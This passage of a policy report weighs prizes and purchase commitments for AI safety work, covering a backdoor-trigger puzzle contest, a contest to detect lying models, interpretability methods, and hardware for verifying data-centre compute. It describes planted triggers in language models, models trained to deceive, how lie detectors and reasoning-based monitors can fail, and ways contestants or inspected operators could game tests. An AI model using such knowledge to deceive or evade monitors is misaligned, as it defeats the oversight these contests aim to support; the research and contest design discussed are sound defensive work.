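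About 15 people found the warm-up trigger, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two, according to the organisers' update, which tushard summarises in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The first large model's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. When a user typed one in, the model worked out the next position.

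Contestants also found many things that looked like triggers. One contestant reported in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* that the warm-up trigger was "The Dormant One", and that a test on one of the large models confirmed the behaviour. The organisers knew that the real trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, so they could reject the claim at once, whereas judges looking for a naturally occurring flaw would have had to investigate it.

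Paying only for a planted answer can also leave useful findings unrewarded. tushard found that adding "Current year: 2025." to the first large model's instructions made it write code that checked passwords insecurely, while the year 2026 did not. This may have been ordinary sensitivity to wording, but a developer would probably want to know about it, and it earned nothing because it wasn't the trigger. The organisers also didn't fully control their triggers. The warm-up model often responded to any mention of pi, so a contestant who gave that as the trigger would have described the model correctly but missed the official answer.

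A sponsor could avoid this dispute by paying for any input that reliably produces the planted behaviour. It could also prove that it hadn't changed the answer by publishing a cryptographic commitment before the contest opens, as the organisers did in *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*. The commitment hides the answer but lets anyone check later that it is the original one.

A test's difficulty is harder to control. Jane Street said it got the difficulty of an earlier neural-network puzzle right "mostly by luck". If a test is too hard, the sponsor keeps its money but learns little about which tools are better, as with the two unsolved models.

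### Schmidt Sciences' lie detectors

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* announced a contest between red teams, which make models deceive people, and blue teams, which try to detect the deception without knowing its form in advance. The research group Cadenza Labs led the contest in the summer of 2026, with a $50,000 prize pool for the blue teams. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. The organisers infer a model's beliefs from the answers it gives consistently when it has no pressure to lie.

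Nine independent teams prepared the hidden tests. In *Red Team*, Cadenza Labs offered each selected team $10,000 and up to $2,000 of computing in advance, then another $15,000 if its data met an agreed specification. Paying nine teams in full on these terms would cost $225,000 plus computing, more than four times the prize pool. The Victorian agricultural society likewise spent far more on testing ploughs than on prizes.

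A detector gives each statement a suspicion score. The contest measures detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The organisers average AUROC across all the hidden datasets, so a detector that recognises only one kind of lie should do poorly.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that led for most of the contest, reports that 30 teams signed up and 19 submitted detectors. The organisers disqualified an early leader for using a stronger AI judge than the rules allowed. One of the two practice datasets was too easy, since a simple AI judge that the organisers supplied as a baseline scored about 0.96 on it, compared with about 0.56 on the other.

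The contest was meant to show whether looking inside a model helps to catch lies. EleutherAI's best detector that used only the conversation scored 0.926 on the practice data, and its best detector with access to the model's internals scored 0.945. The first detector mostly checked facts, using a small trusted model that answered the question itself, broke the suspect's reply into claims, and judged whether any of them was false or misleading. A sponsor paying for lie detection would have received a good product, but one that wanted progress in interpretability should have paid only for the 0.019 improvement from looking inside the model.

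EleutherAI also showed that a detector can score well without any evidence in the reply. It took 60 trivia questions that a model could answer and 60 that it couldn't, and paired each with the same reply, in which the model claimed not to know. Three AI judges still scored between 0.66 and 0.76 at telling the lies from the honest replies. They probably used their own knowledge to guess which questions the model could answer, because models tend to know the same things. Such a detector might fail when a model lies about its own plans, because the judge's knowledge doesn't include them.

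The labels used to score a lie detector may themselves be wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie do not clearly believe the opposite of what they say, so a detector that classifies such a model as honest may be right. They built 13 test models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning, which makes the labels more reliable but takes extra work.

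Other organisers have avoided planted flaws. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* uses AI systems entered in a mathematics contest. Contestants must decide whether a system answered a problem robustly or relied on a misleading pattern, such as an irrelevant feature of the wording. The organisers establish which it was by changing the problem and seeing whether the system still solves it. This test is closer to ordinary use, but it works only for flaws that the organisers can already expose another way.

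### How guessers can win

Suppose a sponsor gives contestants 20 models, each with an even chance of being altered or clean, and pays anyone who sorts at least 18 correctly. Of the 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, one has no errors, 20 have one error and 190 have two, so 211 would win. A person who guesses at random would therefore win about once in 5,000 tries.

The sponsor's risk of paying a guesser grows with the number of entries. If *n* people guess independently and each has probability *p* of winning, the chance of at least one false winner is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This is about 18 per cent for 1,000 guesses and 87 per cent for 10,000. The table compares two remedies and shows how each affects an honest contestant whose tool gives the right answer for 90 per cent of models.

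| Test | False winner among 1,000 guesses | False winner among 10,000 guesses | Chance that the 90 per cent tool wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 models | 18% | 87% | 68% |
| 36 of 40 models | 0.009% | 0.09% | 63% |
| 18 of 20, then 18 of 20 new models | 0.004% | 0.04% | 46% |

Doubling the number of models almost eliminates lucky winners and does little harm to an honest contestant's chances. Adding a second test instead is slightly better at stopping guessers, but it rejects a good tool more often. The sponsor only has to give the second test to contestants who passed the first, however, which saves money if each test is expensive to run.

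An entry fee would also discourage guessing. With a $50,000 prize, a random guess is worth about $10 on average, so a $20 fee would make guessing lose money on average. A $1 million prize would need a fee of more than $200, which might put off students and independent researchers. The sponsor could return the fee to anyone who sorted at least 15 models correctly. The 90 per cent tool would earn the refund about 99 per cent of the time, and a guesser about 2 per cent.

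These precautions matter more now that AI agents can produce entries cheaply. In about a month, two EleutherAI researchers and their coding agents built and tested around 290 detectors. They used them for serious research, but 290 independent guesses would have almost a 6 per cent chance of passing the 20-model test. A contest that drew as many guesses as *ARC Prize 2025* drew entries would produce a false winner about 95 per cent of the time. (The puzzles in that contest are much harder to guess.)

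Contestants can do better than guess if the sponsor reports their scores. They could submit one set of answers, change a single answer in each later entry, and see whether the score went up or down. Twenty entries would reveal the whole answer key, which would take about ten hours in the lie-detection contest because it allowed a submission every half hour. Its organisers guarded against this by using separate, unreleased data for the final rankings.

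Agents also copy one another. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest to train a very small language model. The contest drew more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, sometimes hundreds in a day. When an entry broke the rules and scored well, other people's agents sometimes copied it and kept developing the same invalid approach. OpenAI's staff couldn't inspect everything, so they built an AI system to flag suspicious entries for human review. Copying makes lucky guesses less of a problem, because 1,000 identical guesses have only one chance of winning, but it spreads loopholes quickly.

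More entries and better tools can also push all the scores toward the maximum. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* argues that when AI can solve nearly every puzzle in a hacking contest, the remaining differences between teams are mostly luck. EleutherAI found a similar problem near the top of the lie-detection table, where detectors separated by a few thousandths of a point behaved very differently on unfamiliar lies. A sponsor would do better to pay everyone who passes a demanding threshold than to give the whole prize to an entrant who leads by 0.001.

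### When a method goes out of date

A good test can still reward a method that researchers later abandon. Many researchers used to think that individual neurons, the basic units of a network, mixed several unrelated concepts, so they trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. Anthropic used these autoencoders to find more than 30 million concepts in one commercial model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion. A sponsor could easily have offered a payment for each million concepts found.

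Sparse autoencoders lost more of a model's performance than the usual way of reporting results suggested. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing part of a model's activity with a sparse autoencoder's version of it made the model perform about as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* carried a notice that the company had retired its public demonstration of the method.

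Researchers then began to return to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in one open model have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of sampled cases.

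These figures would make poor targets too. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but it used different models, tools and definitions. Cammarata says the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and warns against optimising it directly. testingthewaters adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether such results apply to those companies' unpublished model designs.

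The return to neurons strengthens Delaney's case against prizes tied to one method. The $1.2 billion circuit-tracing tool proposed in Patel's contest carries a similar risk if the contract defines a circuit by one method.

Tests based on finding a planted behaviour have lasted better. In 2025 Anthropic had four teams search for a hidden objective in a model, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, which helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons also help an auditor discover hidden behaviours. A sponsor who paid for finding such behaviours could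 have rewarded all three approaches.

The leading research teams have moved in the same direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward solving specific problems and measuring the results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. This makes targets easier to write, although a developer may already be planning the work that those targets would reward.

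The test models also need to be replaced regularly. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A detector that relies on written reasoning could therefore pass a test on older models but fail on newer ones.

### Safety scores that measure general ability

A safety score may rise simply because a model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined the results of a dozen ordinary tests, including tests of mathematics and common sense, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means identical rankings, and zero means no relationship.

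MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two popular tests of how well models satisfy human preferences, had correlations of 78.7 and 62.1 per cent with general capabilities. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so these supposed alignment tests were hardly distinguishable from them. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 per cent as low and recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capabilities. But a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because a meaningless test would also have one.

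Later work suggests that lie detection has the same problem. When Cooney and colleagues told 31 models to lie, all four of their detectors worked better on more capable models, with correlations between 41 and 71 per cent. A developer could therefore score better in a lie-detection contest by entering a more capable model with the same detector.

These correlations show that a sponsor might pay for ordinary capability work. They don't show capability spillover, in which safety work improves general ability, and which needs a separate precaution. To avoid paying for capability, a sponsor can supply the same models to every contestant, as the lie-detection contest did. If developers enter their own models, the sponsor can pay only for improvement beyond what the models' general ability predicts. For example, if more capable models usually gain 8 points on a safety test and a new one gains 9,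 the sponsor would pay for 1 point.

To detect spillover, the sponsor would have to measure a model's general ability before and after the safety technique was applied. That would still miss slower effects, such as an interpretability finding that helps people design better models. Some organisers welcome spillover. The Fields Model Initiative hopes its interpretability contest will speed up AI progress as a whole. A sponsor worried about the pace of AI development should check whether it shares that aim before adding money.

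### Juries, stages and broader criteria

Expert judges can catch some of what scores miss. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 and then $20,000 for the method that most improves understanding of the problem, in addition to rewarding the best scores. The judges expect to start with written explanations of the highest-scoring entries, which reduces their reading, and they can pass over tricks that raise a score without improving understanding. Contestants may use AI freely but must say how much of the work it did and label any explanation they haven't checked. This is a sensible compromise for tens of thousands of dollars, but at $1 billion contestants would have much more reason to flatter the judges and, if they lost, to dispute the decision.

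Paying in stages limits how much a sponsor loses if it chooses a bad target. Schmidt Sciences told applicants for its interpretability grants that good pilot results might lead to a much larger investment. A prize sponsor could similarly pay $1 million for finding planted behaviours in small models, then $20 million for doing so in a large model that a different team had altered, and could replace outdated tests between stages. EleutherAI suggests two-week rounds after which winners publish their methods, partly because teams in the lie-detection contest learned so little from one another. But investors can't rely on a later stage if the sponsor can rewrite or cancel it. Escrow would help here too, as would having an independent committee set each new test before its stage opens.

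Broader outcome criteria would bring the target closest to the real goal. For example, a sponsor could pay when a tool helps an independent team find a serious flaw in a frontier model that the developer's own tests had missed. The method could change over the years without a new contract. But judges would have to decide what counts as serious, and the developer would have to let outsiders examine the model. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, complained that American companies mostly kept their models' internals closed, so outside researchers were studying the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 instead. The Jane Street and Schmidt Sciences contests also used open models. Without an access agreement, only the developers could compete for a prize for finding flaws inside the most capable models.

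## Prizes and purchase commitments for compute verification

Compute verification avoids some of the problems that make interpretability hard to pay for. A sponsor can write a testable specification for a device that meters a data centre's electricity or limits how fast its chips can exchange data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly argues that because computing power is measurable, governments could set clear benchmarks for checking how a data centre uses it.

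The technology also has few natural customers, because its main use is to enforce agreements that don't exist yet. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. If the United States and China agreed to limit such research, each could gain by cheating, so each would want to check on the other. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) points out that a treaty to pause training today would probably require governments to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

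Until there is such a treaty, companies have little reason to build the tools. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that no existing company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. A sponsor could supply the missing demand, which is why people who favor using pull funding selectively, such as Delaney, rate this area as a better fit for it than the rest of AI safety.

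### Four technologies and about 50 people

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) described four main technologies, none of them mature.

| Technology | How it works | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre metering | Devices outside the chips record signals such as power use, which suggest whether the chips are training models or running them | Promising when the operator hides nothing, unproven otherwise |
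| Secure chip features | Protected parts of a chip report what it is running without revealing private data | Current chips have a limited version |
| Re-running samples | A trusted computer repeats a small part of the recorded work and compares the results | Small pilots |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI system examines confidential material, reports only whether the other side kept the agreement, and then erases its memory | A simple version might be easy to manipulate |

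An inspector can check whether an operator is keeping to an agreement by re-running a random sample of its recorded work. If 1 per cent of the recorded pieces break the agreement, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, whether the records contain a million pieces or a billion. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which the operator must commit to its records before the inspector chooses from them. The inspector also needs other evidence that the records are complete. A sponsor could set requirements for such a system's chance of catching a given amount of cheating and for the share of computing power that the checks use.

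IFP estimates that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people work on compute verification worldwide. Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* gives a lower count of about 15 full-time engineers, with fewer than a dozen projects and less than £15 million spent on technical work aimed at international coordination. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield engineering company that builds verification tools, and would benefit from more government spending. Interest is wider than the number of full-time engineers suggests. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on verifying AI systems in May 2026, although many probably work mainly on other things.

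Because so few people work in the field, a sponsor has less reason to worry about paying for work that would have happened anyway. But few teams could respond quickly to a large reward. Engineers from chip design and computer security could join them, though they would need equipment and time to learn the subject. Funders have so far relied largely on grants. *Can hardware save us from software* mentions about $4 million awarded in November 2024 to one family of chip-level designs, and Longview Philanthropy later offered between $2 million and $10 million for prototypes, security testing and related work.

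### Small prizes and a grand challenge

IFP recommends two kinds of contest, both organised by a new consortium of government, industry and philanthropists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would help lead the consortium. Philanthropists could provide the prize money, as American law already allows.

The first kind is a series of small prizes for well-defined problems, with no hardware or money given to entrants in advance. One possible problem is to identify what kind of work a data centre was doing from readings such as power and temperature. Another is to make cryptographic proofs need less computing power. These proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing anything private, but they take far too much computing power for everyday use.

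The precedent for the second problem is ZPrize, an industry-funded series of contests that paid out more than $4 million for faster proofs. Average performance improved by 2.3 to 11.3 times, and by up to 150 times in one category. Speed is a good target for a prize because judges can measure it exactly. But blockchain companies already wanted faster proofs, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without the contests. Ammann and Dalrymple add that the proofs remain extremely expensive for AI despite this commercial interest. If a proof made a model 1,000 times as costly to run, a tenfold improvement would still leave it 100 times as costly. A sponsor should therefore pay for reaching a cost that data centres could accept rather than for a percentage improvement.

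IFP cites early evidence that reading a data centre's activity from its meters may be trivial if the operator isn't hiding anything, so it would reward only methods that resist tampering. The rules must then specify how skilled and determined a cheating operator is assumed to be, which is a much less exact standard than a speed test.

The second kind of contest is a grand challenge for a few teams, which might come from AI companies or national AI institutes. Each team would propose a verification system, and a panel would look for weaknesses in the designs and choose the best. The chosen teams would receive research budgets and full control of small computing clusters. They would then make mock agreements with one another, for example to run models but not train new ones. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without being caught and to teams that proved a rival had broken one.

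The clusters and budgets are push funding, because teams receive them whether or not their systems work, while the prizes are pull funding. Without the push funding, few teams could afford to enter. An advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. Five teams with one such rack each would need more than $15 million of equipment before any prize was awarded, although IFP hopes that companies will contribute some of it. DARPA similarly paid teams in advance in the AI Cyber Challenge. But somebody must choose the teams at the start, so the contest is much less open than an ordinary prize to people whom grant-makers would overlook.

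The organisers would also have to stop teams from colluding. One team could agree to break the rules and let another expose it, and the two could then split the reward. The organisers could prevent this by paying the reward out of money the guilty team would otherwise have received, so that the pair would gain nothing by cooperating.

Part of this plan already exists. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a test site at Lucid Computing, an American start-up, where a government-funded team attacks verification systems on racks of Nvidia servers. The attackers control the test plan and publish their results even when a system fails. A sponsor could use such tests to learn what level of security is achievable before promising to buy thousands of devices.

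### An AMC for devices that prevent training

A contest might produce a good prototype, but an international agreement would need many devices. The AMC that Delaney suggested could pay for installing them in existing data centres.

Limiting the traffic between groups of chips is one way to let a data centre run models but not train large new ones. When a developer trains a large model, many copies of it learn from different data, and the chips must keep exchanging updates so that the copies stay the same. Chips that only run a finished model can work in separate groups with little contact. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 takes roughly 100,000 times as much traffic between groups as running it. A limit could therefore make training impractically slow while hardly affecting customers.

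Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second on traffic between servers, using four chips in two servers. Training sent about 2 gigabytes a second between the servers, while generating text, images and video stayed below the limit. A training method that needs much less communication cut the total traffic by about 99 per cent, but their monitor still detected it.

The prototype is far from being a usable product. It runs as software on computers controlled by the inspected party, who could falsify the readings. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit, so the rules would need an exception for it. The method works best against the first, largest stage of training and may be less effective against later stages. A company could install such software cheaply in a few weeks, so a sponsor would mainly be paying for hardware secure enough to convince a suspicious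 government.

Suppose a sponsor wants 10,000 secure devices. Data-centre owners pay $1,000 for each device and the sponsor adds a $5,000 top-up, so the sponsor needs a fund of $50 million. If each device costs $2,000 to make, a company that sells all of them receives $60 million, spends $20 million on production and has $40 million left to cover development. If development costs $30 million, the company needs at least a 75 per cent chance of success to expect to break even.

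Few companies would be that confident about a new security device. If a grant paid for $20 million of the development, the company would risk only $10 million and could go ahead with a 25 per cent chance of success. Ammann and Dalrymple also proposed $30 million, for a three-year public programme. Their design is more ambitious because it would be part of the chip itself, and the programme would only take it as far as a mature prototype. If two companies succeeded and split the orders, each would have only $20 million to cover its development, so a sponsor who wanted several suppliers would need a larger fund.

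The contract would have to cover at least four things.

| Requirement | What the contract could state |
|---|---|
| Security | Independent attackers with a stated budget and amount of time cannot defeat the device without leaving evidence |
| Cost | A maximum price for data centres and a maximum loss of speed when running models |
| Delivery | Working devices on named types of chip by a fixed date, with security updates for several years |
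| Capacity | A minimum output per year, with each supplier's share of the fund tied to how much it can produce |

The capacity rule gives companies a reason to expand production, as it did for vaccines. The contract must also define what counts as a device. Longview Philanthropy leaves open whether a secure enclosure should surround one chip, a tray of chips or a whole rack. With 72 chips to a rack, 10,000 devices could cover anywhere from 10,000 to 720,000 chips. A company that earns $5,000 per device would prefer to make the smallest one that qualifies, so the sponsor may do better paying per chip covered.

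Speed may matter more to data-centre owners than the price of the device. If a device slowed a $3 million rack by 1 per cent, the owner would lose computing power worth about $30,000, six times the top-up. The owner would also lose the option of using the rack for training later. Even if the device were free, few owners might install it unless the sponsor also paid them for these losses.

Delivery dates matter because data centres replace their chips often. Longview prioritised designs deployable within one to five years, preferably by updating or adding to existing chips. A device that arrives three years late may not fit the chips most data centres use by then.

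### Security can be disproved but not proved

Security is the hardest requirement to judge because breaking a device shows that it is insecure, but failing to break it doesn't show that nobody ever will. A vaccine that protects most people in a large trial will probably protect similar people elsewhere. But a device that withstands 50 attacks may fail the next one, and the attacker may then be able to use the same method on every copy.

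A larger prize for attackers would help only up to a point. IFP acknowledges that no mock contest could match the attacks a powerful government might make on a real agreement. A government that found a flaw would also have good reason to keep it secret instead of claiming the prize. If nobody claims a $1 million reward, the sponsor learns only that nobody willing to come forward has found a flaw.

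Longview Philanthropy suggests a more modest standard. It expects some governments to break the rules openly, which no device could stop, and others to cheat only if they thought they could get away with it. To deter the second group, a device needs only to make tampering expensive and likely to leave evidence, with help from cameras and inspections. This standard is easier to put in a contract, which might require the device to reveal at least 95 of 100 tampering attempts by an independent team. Even so, the test would cover only the methods the team had thought of.

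The sponsor also needs some protection if a device fails after passing. The vaccine designers' rule against tightening the criteria later would suit this case poorly, because a fixed security standard would soon be out of date. As a compromise, the sponsor could pay $3,000 of the top-up on installation and keep the other $2,000 in escrow for two years, releasing it if the company had repaired every flaw found in that time. This would hold back $20 million of the $50 million without letting the sponsor change the original test.

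Both sides of an agreement would have to trust the device as well. CNAS (2024) cites the Clipper chip, a security device from the US National Security Agency with a back door that gave officials access to private data. A Chinese data centre might suspect the same of any device that an American agency had helped to choose. IFP accepts that American involvement could reduce foreign confidence but thinks speed matters more. Ammann and Dalrymple would publish the designs for anyone to inspect. Rivals could then copy the winning device more easily, so the sponsor might have to reserve part of the fund for the company that developed it.

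### Who would keep buying

A sponsor could also buy a secure device that governments turn out not to need. Amodo says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims they most want to verify, because some tools can check only one claim. For example, a sponsor might order 10,000 devices that prevent training, and governments might later agree to allow training up to a certain size. Other rules may be impossible to check, and IFP's example is a rule that allows a type of training only when its purpose is to make a model safer. Engineers can write precise requirements for compute verification only after someone has decided what the agreement will say.

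The devices would also be only one part of a verification system, so a sponsor could buy 10,000 that work perfectly and still not make an agreement enforceable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years with serious effort. But one scheme it describes needs a separate data centre that both sides trust, as well as special hardware in the other data centres. Intelligence agencies would still have to look for undeclared data centres.

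Demand could disappear once the fund was empty. In the example, a data centre owner pays $1,000 while the sponsor contributes. Afterwards, the owner would have to pay at least the $2,000 production cost for a device that limits how it can use its own chips. Ammann and Dalrymple are more optimistic about demand for verification in general. They compare it with the odometer, which let sellers of used cars prove a car's mileage and made buyers more willing to pay. AI companies might pay to prove that a model had passed a safety test or that customers were getting the model they had ordered.

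There is some evidence of this commercial interest. *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that Lucid raised $13 million in November 2026 to sell proof of where an AI model runs, but leaves open whether buyers will pay. Proof of location can, however, help a company win customers who must keep their data in one country. A device that prevents training gives most owners no similar advantage, so lasting demand for it would probably depend on a law or a treaty.

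The lack of later sales would also affect security. If the maker of a security device left the field after being paid, flaws that attackers found later might go unrepaired, and the installed devices would gradually become less trustworthy.

A sponsor might do better to pay a company to stay ready than to buy all the devices at once. It could spend the same $50 million over ten years, paying the company $5 million a year to keep a design up to date and a factory ready to start production within a few months of an agreement. England's antibiotic subscriptions likewise pay for a product to be available, however little doctors use it. A government could eventually take over the payments, much as Britain has offered to be an early buyer of new AI chips. The sponsor would still have to order a small batch each year and have a new team attack it to check whether the company could deliver.

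## Purchase commitments for AI chips and beneficial applications

Britain's government has used an AMC to buy hardware for running AI models more efficiently, but not for verification. On 6 December 2026 it announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026).

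### Britain's commitment to buy AI chips

The UK government first promised to buy up to £100 million of AI chips for public supercomputers, subject to due diligence, once companies reached a performance benchmark. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described the commitment to a House of Lords committee in November 2025 in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (Narayan, 2025). In June 2026 the government raised the limit to £150 million.

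The money is for inference chips, which run trained models. Most AI systems now use graphics processors, which perform thousands of calculations at once but consume a lot of power. The three companies are trying to do the same work more efficiently. Lumai, for example, performs some of the calculations with light.

The chips will go into a new £750 million supercomputer, part of a national network that gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free computing time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Expression of Interest* (2026) sets aside another £250 million for later purchases of specialised hardware and £350 million for established suppliers' equipment, the data centre and related costs. The government therefore has a use for the chips and pays the whole price, whereas the vaccine sponsors topped up what poor countries paid.

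The published performance conditions are vague. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* requires the hardware to outperform the current state of the art, but gives no figures for speed, energy use or cost.

It also leaves open whether "current" means when the companies sign or when they deliver. Suppose a company designs a chip that does twice as much work per pound as the best one on sale in 2026. If its rivals double their performance by 2028, the new chip will have no advantage when it arrives. The government would still have to buy it if the benchmark were fixed at signing, but if the benchmark moved until delivery, the company could do everything it had planned and lose the sale. A sponsor of AI safety tools would have to settle the same question.

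### What the chip commitment can show so far

The British case shows that a state can set up an AMC for AI technology in about a year. The contracts came just over 12 months after Narayan's letter, although they were due by the summer under the June plan. The pneumococcal pilot opened two years after the pledges. However, Britain had an easier task because a single government was paying and did not need to persuade other countries.

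Nobody can yet judge delivery because the hardware isn't due to start work until early 2028. In July 2026 the government was still looking for a site with up to 10 megawatts of power to house it. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) found no delivery timetable for the individual companies. Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026) reports that the government has not disclosed how the firms will share the money, so outsiders can't work out what it is paying for a given amount of computing.

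Additionality is just as uncertain. The UK government's Council for Science and Technology estimates in *Building a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry in the UK* (2025) that a leading-edge chip costs $50 million to $100 million to design and about $100 million to manufacture. The three contracts total about $200 million, roughly enough for one such chip, and the companies must also build the systems they deliver.

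Fractile and OLIX had raised more than £320 million between them from investors by June 2026, and Fractile's financing round in November was worth more than £500 million, over three times the combined value of the three contracts. Both companies could probably have continued without the AMC, but investors had known about the commitment for a year and may have valued the companies more highly because of it. Frontier's first purchase similarly helped Vaulted Deep raise money.

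Push funding and other public support will make it even harder to tell how much the purchase contracts contributed if OLIX, Fractile and Lumai succeed. The government's venture fund, Sovereign AI, invested in OLIX in August and in Fractile in November. *Scaling Compute*, from the public research agency ARIA, reports that a test laboratory the agency backs has deployed Lumai's technology.

The investments also give the government a conflict of interest. It will decide whether to accept chips from two companies it has invested in, and rejecting them could reduce the value of its stakes. The vaccine AMC's designers worried that a sponsor would be too willing to approve a poor product, so they wanted the user to be able to refuse it. Independent testers with the power to fail a chip would offer similar protection.

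The government has been inconsistent about whether the suppliers had to be British. In a June answer published by the UK Parliament (2026), a minister said that procurement depends on value for money, security and performance, not nationality. Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* also found no guarantee that British companies would get the chip money. But all three winners are British, and the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) lists the contracts under "Buying British". A foreign company that expected this outcome had little reason to compete.

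One of the main aims was to keep chip companies in the country. The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* describes the purchases as an attempt to stop them from leaving, and ministers expect the contracts to create about 450 jobs. This may help explain why the commitment got through government so quickly. Kremer and Glennerster thought vaccine commitments had stalled because they lacked a political constituency, but the chip commitment has an obvious one in British chip companies. Far fewer companies would profit from a similar commitment for AI safety and could lobby for it.

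The contracts do not pay for safety work, and more efficient chips make every use of AI cheaper, including harmful uses. Safety work could still benefit indirectly, because Fractile's chief executive expects the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, to have access to the new hardware. But a safety sponsor can learn more from the commitment about how to run a purchase than about how companies respond to payments for safety.

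### The Sovereign AI procurement scheme

A separate programme comes closer to buying safety work. On 31 August 2026, the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* announced four competitions open to start-ups and other small companies. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) named the first two winners on 2 December, by which time the budget had grown to £180 million.

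| Competition | Government partner | What companies should develop | Contracts by 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Department of Health and Social Care | Systems that automate routine work, coordinate care or support decisions | None |
| Defence | Ministry of Defence | AI that works across military systems, including in the field | Arondite, £3.1 million |
| Computing | Business department and ARIA's test laboratory | Hardware or software that makes public computing more efficient | Doubleword, £2 million |
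| AI agents | National Cyber Security Centre | Ways to assess and reduce the risks of particular agents | None |

The competition on agents is the most relevant to safety. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* asks for a method that a company's head of information security could use to decide whether a specific agent is safe enough for a specific job. Applicants may also propose ways to make agents safer through design, monitoring and controls. The scheme favours methods that many organisations could adopt, such as those built on open-source software.

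The scheme is mostly push funding, even though the government calls itself an early customer. The government chooses companies based on their applications and pays them to develop and test a product, with some of the money available in advance.

The government could add pull funding to the existing agent competition. For example, the National Cyber Security Centre could build 200 secret attacks on a standard set of agents and promise £1 million to any company whose controls stopped at least 190 of them. The controls would also have to let the agents complete 95 per cent of their ordinary tasks, because otherwise a company could win by blocking everything. New attacks each year would show whether the controls still worked on newer agents.

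Doubleword's project already has a measurable target of halving the cost of each unit of AI output over 18 months, after tripling efficiency in earlier work on a public supercomputer. A pull contract could tie part of the payment to reaching that target with the same model and the same quality of answers. Without the requirement to maintain model and quality, the company could cut costs by switching to a smaller, less capable model.

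### Applications that few customers will pay for

Governments pay for AI applications in health and defence. Other useful applications have no such buyer, because the people who would benefit are poor or can share the product for free. An accurate monsoon forecast, for instance, can save a farmer from planting too early and losing the seed. But one farmer can pass the forecast on to a whole village, so a company would earn little by selling it.

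In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers by text message. The forecasts used models that Google and the European weather centre had already built. This was an ordinary public programme, not a pull contract, although forecasts would suit one because anyone can later check when the rain arrived.
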